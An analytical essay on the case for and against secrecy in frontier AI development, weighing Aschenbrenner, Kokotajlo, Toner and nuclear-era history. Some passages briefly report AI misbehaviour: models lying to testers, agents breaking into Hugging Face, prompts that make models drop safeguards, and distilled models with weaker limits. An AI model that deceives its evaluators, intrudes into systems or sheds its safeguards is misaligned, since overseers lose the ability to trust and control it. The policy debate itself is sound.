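In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a laboratory well ahead of its rivals can "spend some of our lead" on safety problems, while one about to be overtaken cannot. He imagines officials who have ambiguous test results for a new system and are deciding whether to delay the next training run by three months when they learn that China has stolen the weights.

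Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. With that lead, the Americans could delay for three months and still be four months ahead. If the rival already had the weights, the same delay would put the Americans three months behind, and the officials would probably skip it. Aschenbrenner adds that the leader's precautions would no longer matter, because everyone would depend on the thief's. Theft of a training method does less damage, since the rival still has to find the computing power and do the training, but it also helps the rival catch up sooner.

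This is a good argument for guarding a lead if the leader uses it to work on safety, but secrecy doesn't guarantee that. A government that fears losing a race may use every spare month to get further ahead, and outsiders can't tell whether a secret project is doing so. Aschenbrenner isn't confident that a government project would handle these choices well, only that startups would probably do worse.

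Some findings also help attackers directly, which is a reason for secrecy even without a race. If someone publishes a working attack on a common encryption method, any criminal able to run it can use it. None of the critics of secrecy discussed below proposes publishing such findings.

### What distillation shows

The government's main public evidence that rivals are narrowing the American lead concerns distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of industrial-scale distillation. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' AI strategy and said Moonshot had drawn on 18 American models, among them Claude Fable 5. The companies allegedly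 spread their requests across many accounts, cloud services and resellers to avoid detection. Anthropic had earlier disclosed more than 16 million exchanges through over 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When it banned accounts, others replaced them within hours.

Distillation is a safety problem as well as a commercial one. According to Just Security, research suggests that a distilled model can keep much of the original's ability but have weaker limits on its use. If its developer publishes the weights, anyone can download it.

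But classification would have done little to prevent this. The Chinese companies allegedly worked through products that American companies sell, so they didn't need secret papers or model weights. To cut them off, the government would have to stop the sales or restrict them to customers it trusts, a much bigger step than classifying research.

Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much they gained from distillation. Helen Toner, who runs a Georgetown University research center and used to sit on OpenAI's board, judged in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that distillation cannot copy a model wholesale and is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued that abilities acquired through distillation may not last as companies get better at detecting it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses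 China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

### "Digital nuclear weapons"

On June 30, 2026, CIA Director John Ratcliffe said it would not be misplaced to call the capabilities of frontier models "akin to digital nuclear weapons." Taken literally, the comparison would support something like the born secret rule.

Ratcliffe was not asking for secrecy, though. His prepared remarks, published by the CIA as *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026), are mostly about adopting new technology faster. He told an audience of technology companies that the agency had cut its buying times, would take "smart risks" and could not wait for a risk-free approach to AI. He would hardly have encouraged these companies to sell the agency more of a technology he thought had to be locked away like a warhead.

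Gibbons thinks the nuclear analogy is useful to the extent that it shows the danger of giving single individuals so much responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can make a release decision that eventually harms millions of people. On that reading, the analogy counts against secrecy wherever secrecy reduces the number of people who can question such decisions.

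### A few dozen judges

Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher behind the AI Futures Project's essay on secret training, used to hold a view close to Aschenbrenner's, that openness would intensify the race and reward whoever cut corners. He now thinks rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and that the Chinese government will learn what American laboratories are doing whether or not the American public does. If he is right, secrecy mainly hides the work from people who might notice a mistake.

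Kokotajlo compares a secret AI project to the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Their colleagues did the calculations, argued and concluded that it was safe. He expects equally high-stakes disputes in a secret AI project, but with "fewer calculations and more speculation." Officials would hesitate to bring in outside experts because each one might leak. He guesses that the insiders would most likely end up trusting systems that did not deserve it.

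The atmosphere example counts against Kokotajlo's case for openness, since a small, secret group got the answer right. But those physicists could rely on well-tested laws. As Kokotajlo points out, AI researchers have no equations that predict what goals a training run will produce, and they cannot reliably measure those goals afterward, so more reviewers with different assumptions would help a lot. How much they would help is unclear, and his estimate that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem is too wide to answer that.

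Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, published by Lawfare, object to secrecy on political grounds. They argue that secret, military and centralized development would concentrate power and feed public suspicion, and that people who distrust AI will refuse to use it. Their preferred model is the Apollo program, which was public and civilian and cost about the same share of national income as the Manhattan Project. They cite nuclear power as a warning, since it lost the public's trust even though, by their count, it has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years. That example is weaker than it looks, because they blame the distrust on fear of radiation and the association with weapons, and neither would have gone away if the government had published more.

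In *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the American system, Quist accepts that the government must classify some information but concedes that this conflicts with citizens' right to know enough to take part in government.

Toner gave the Senate a narrower warning. She spent most of her testimony on how American companies should better protect their intellectual property, but said such concerns "must not be used as an excuse" to withhold information that would help governments and the public understand the risks.

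These critics all want to keep the weights safe, but they object to a secret project because of everything else it would hide. Kokotajlo does not want terrorists to have the weights, Chessen and Martell want expensive models protected from theft, and Toner ranks weights as the highest priority for protection.

### The graphite measurement

Both sides can find support in the 1940s. The usual example in favor of secrecy, which Mark and Scher cite, is the graphite measurement that American physicists withheld in 1940 without a government order. According to *Security Classification of Information*, an admiral who sat in on a uranium committee meeting that April suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary.

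In January 1941 the German physicists Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons to be used in a reactor. In the popular version, Bothe made a mistake that the American paper would have corrected.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) reject most of that account in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. Physicists use millibarns to measure how readily a nucleus absorbs neutrons, and Werner Heisenberg had predicted about 3 for carbon. Bothe measured 9.2 for the purest graphite that German industry made in quantity. He then burned some of it, found that the ash accounted for only 1.7, and attributed the remaining 7.5 to the carbon.

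The real cause was boron, which absorbs neutrons more than 200,000 times as readily as carbon. Bothe's graphite contained about seven boron atoms per million. The ash test missed it because some of the boron escaped during the burning, which scientists did not fully understand until the 1950s. Modern calculations put pure carbon at about 3.2, close to Heisenberg's figure, so Bothe was right that German graphite was unsuitable even though he was wrong about carbon. The Americans had an unusually pure raw material, a petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, while Germany's imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940.

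So the American paper would not have given Germany a reactor, because the Germans would still have needed clean coke, but it might have helped. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist on the British bomb project quoted in *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), wrote that Enrico Fermi's American group faced the same problem and guessed that purer graphite would solve it. The Germans would have learned from a published result that purer graphite was worth buying. One of them, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within months, but Bothe apparently never heard about it directly. The Germans sent their findings to an army office, which distributed them, so poor circulation within their own secret program may have hurt them as much as American silence did.

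The closest AI equivalent of the graphite result is knowing that a particular training idea works at full scale, which would also show a rival where to invest. A laboratory could probably keep that secret for a while. But the graphite secret lasted because few groups were working on the question, and physicists had already failed to keep secret a result that more of them were pursuing.

Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how, in March 1939, Leo Szilard and his allies persuaded the group at Columbia University to hold back its discovery that splitting uranium releases neutrons. A friend cabled Paris to ask Frédéric Joliot's team to do the same. Under the plan, journals would hold the papers as proof of who came first, while cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed to support it.

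Joliot's team had just published its own version of the discovery and would not join the secrecy pact. The French doubted that everyone would keep to it, feared losing credit and money for their work on nuclear power, and thought private copies of the research would reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. An AI company with investors could raise all of these objections today. By February 1940, scientists in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union had worked out that a reactor was possible if they could find a suitable material to slow the neutrons.

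### Spies at Los Alamos

Secrecy became far stricter once the government took over, but the Soviet Union still obtained bomb secrets. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, separately passed them information about the same design. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy. The physicists' earlier silence had also raised Soviet suspicions. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov warned Stalin that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, which he took as a sign of secret weapons work.

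Kokotajlo's conclusion that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from Moscow is nearly right. A few congressional leaders learned of the bomb in 1944 because the project needed their help with money, but most members did not know what the money was for.

Secrecy may still have helped the Manhattan Project despite Soviet spying. Historians often estimate that the spying saved the Soviets a year or two, so better security would have delayed their bomb by about that long. Germany, which the project was racing, is not known to have learned anything important. The Soviets also had to find uranium, build a reactor and produce plutonium, so their first test came four years after Klaus Fuchs described the bomb to them.

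Someone who steals model weights skips nearly all of that, because the file is the finished product and the thief needs only computers to run it. Weights are therefore worth guarding more closely than a bomb design, and a single security failure is more damaging. Secrecy does less for training methods. If rivals would find a method on their own within six months, keeping it secret gains at most six months. Hiding the abilities of a model already on sale gains almost nothing, because a foreign laboratory can buy access and test the model.

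### The plutonium injections

The most serious historical charge against nuclear secrecy is that it hid officials' misconduct. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and its civilian successor injected 18 people with plutonium, most of them hospital patients, and told almost none of them what it was. The doctors wanted to know how quickly the body gets rid of plutonium, to set safety limits for workers. In April 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission memo told staff to keep secret any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits."

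In 1993, the newspaper reporter Eileen Welsome publicly identified some of the patients. President Clinton then set up the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments. The committee found in its October 1995 final report that officials had sometimes kept such information secret because they were concerned about embarrassment and liability.

The doctors in the plutonium experiments were doing safety research, so their case is an uncomfortable precedent for a national AI project. Managers who discovered that their model had been misleading users would have the same motives to hide it, and they could plausibly claim that disclosure would help China. The classification order bans using secrecy to hide embarrassment, but that would be little help to an outsider who had never seen the classified document.

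Still, secrecy did not cause the experiments. Doctors of that period often experimented on patients without proper consent and published the work. Publication helps when a reader is able and willing to object. Government researchers wrote openly for decades about the Tuskegee study, in which they left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated, but the study ended only after the press reported on it in 1972.

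The parallel fits unreleased AI models much better than released ones. Millions of people use a released model, and many complain loudly when it misbehaves, but no one outside the laboratory sees an unreleased one. Kokotajlo guesses that the public typically hears about a new ability three to nine months after it first exists, and he expects the delay to grow.

### Separating weights from warnings

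Most critics of secrecy would guard model weights and working attacks but publish the evidence that models misbehave. Kokotajlo would tell the public what the newest systems can do and have developers publish a safety case, their argument that a system is safe enough. Toner would also disclose safety cases, along with test results, the goals developers train models to pursue, how far AI is automating AI research, and whistleblowers' reports. She would protect weights, training methods, datasets and chip designs, and she told senators that the two lists hardly overlap.

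She is right about weights. They are numbers in a file of several terabytes, and describing how a model lied to its testers reveals none of them. OpenAI, for example, published a 37-page report on the agents that broke into Hugging Face and did not release the model's weights.

Training methods are harder to keep out of warnings. Toner notes that a valuable training secret may fit in a single sentence, and a useful warning may have to include that sentence.

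The overlap is even larger for the automation of AI research, which many researchers fear could speed itself up and get out of control. Anthropic cut most of the best evidence from METR's October report on this automation there because it thought the evidence would help competitors. Perhaps the company cut more than it needed to, but Toner wants outsiders to have this information.

A finding that a particular prompt makes a model drop its safeguards describes both an attack method and misbehavior. Researchers usually withhold a flaw's details until the developer has fixed it, but this doesn't work if the developer doesn't know how to fix the model, because there is then no obvious date to publish.

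Even where the separation works, readers cannot test the evidence. The monitored access that Kokotajlo proposes for outside researchers would solve part of that problem, but it would also open a new route for distillation. The fraudulent accounts that Anthropic found averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, and a diligent safety researcher could easily run that many. A project would at least know who its researchers were, whereas Anthropic did not know who was behind those accounts. Monitored access also wouldn't be enough for researchers who study a model's inner workings. They would have to work on the project's premises.

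For the mixed cases, Toner suggests showing the sensitive part to the government, or to an auditor who works inside the company under a nondisclosure agreement. The auditor could see the sentence about the training step and publish the rest. Someone could also warn the other laboratories privately, much as Szilard wanted physicists to exchange manuscripts. Antitrust law is an obstacle, since company lawyers reportedly advise firms to limit even what they tell each other about distillation.

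Joliot's old objection that every extra copy is another chance for a leak applies to all of these arrangements. Toner replies that the secrets are already exposed. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how its technology worked, and in January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing files about the company's AI chips. An auditor who reads a document inside a company's own offices adds little to that risk.
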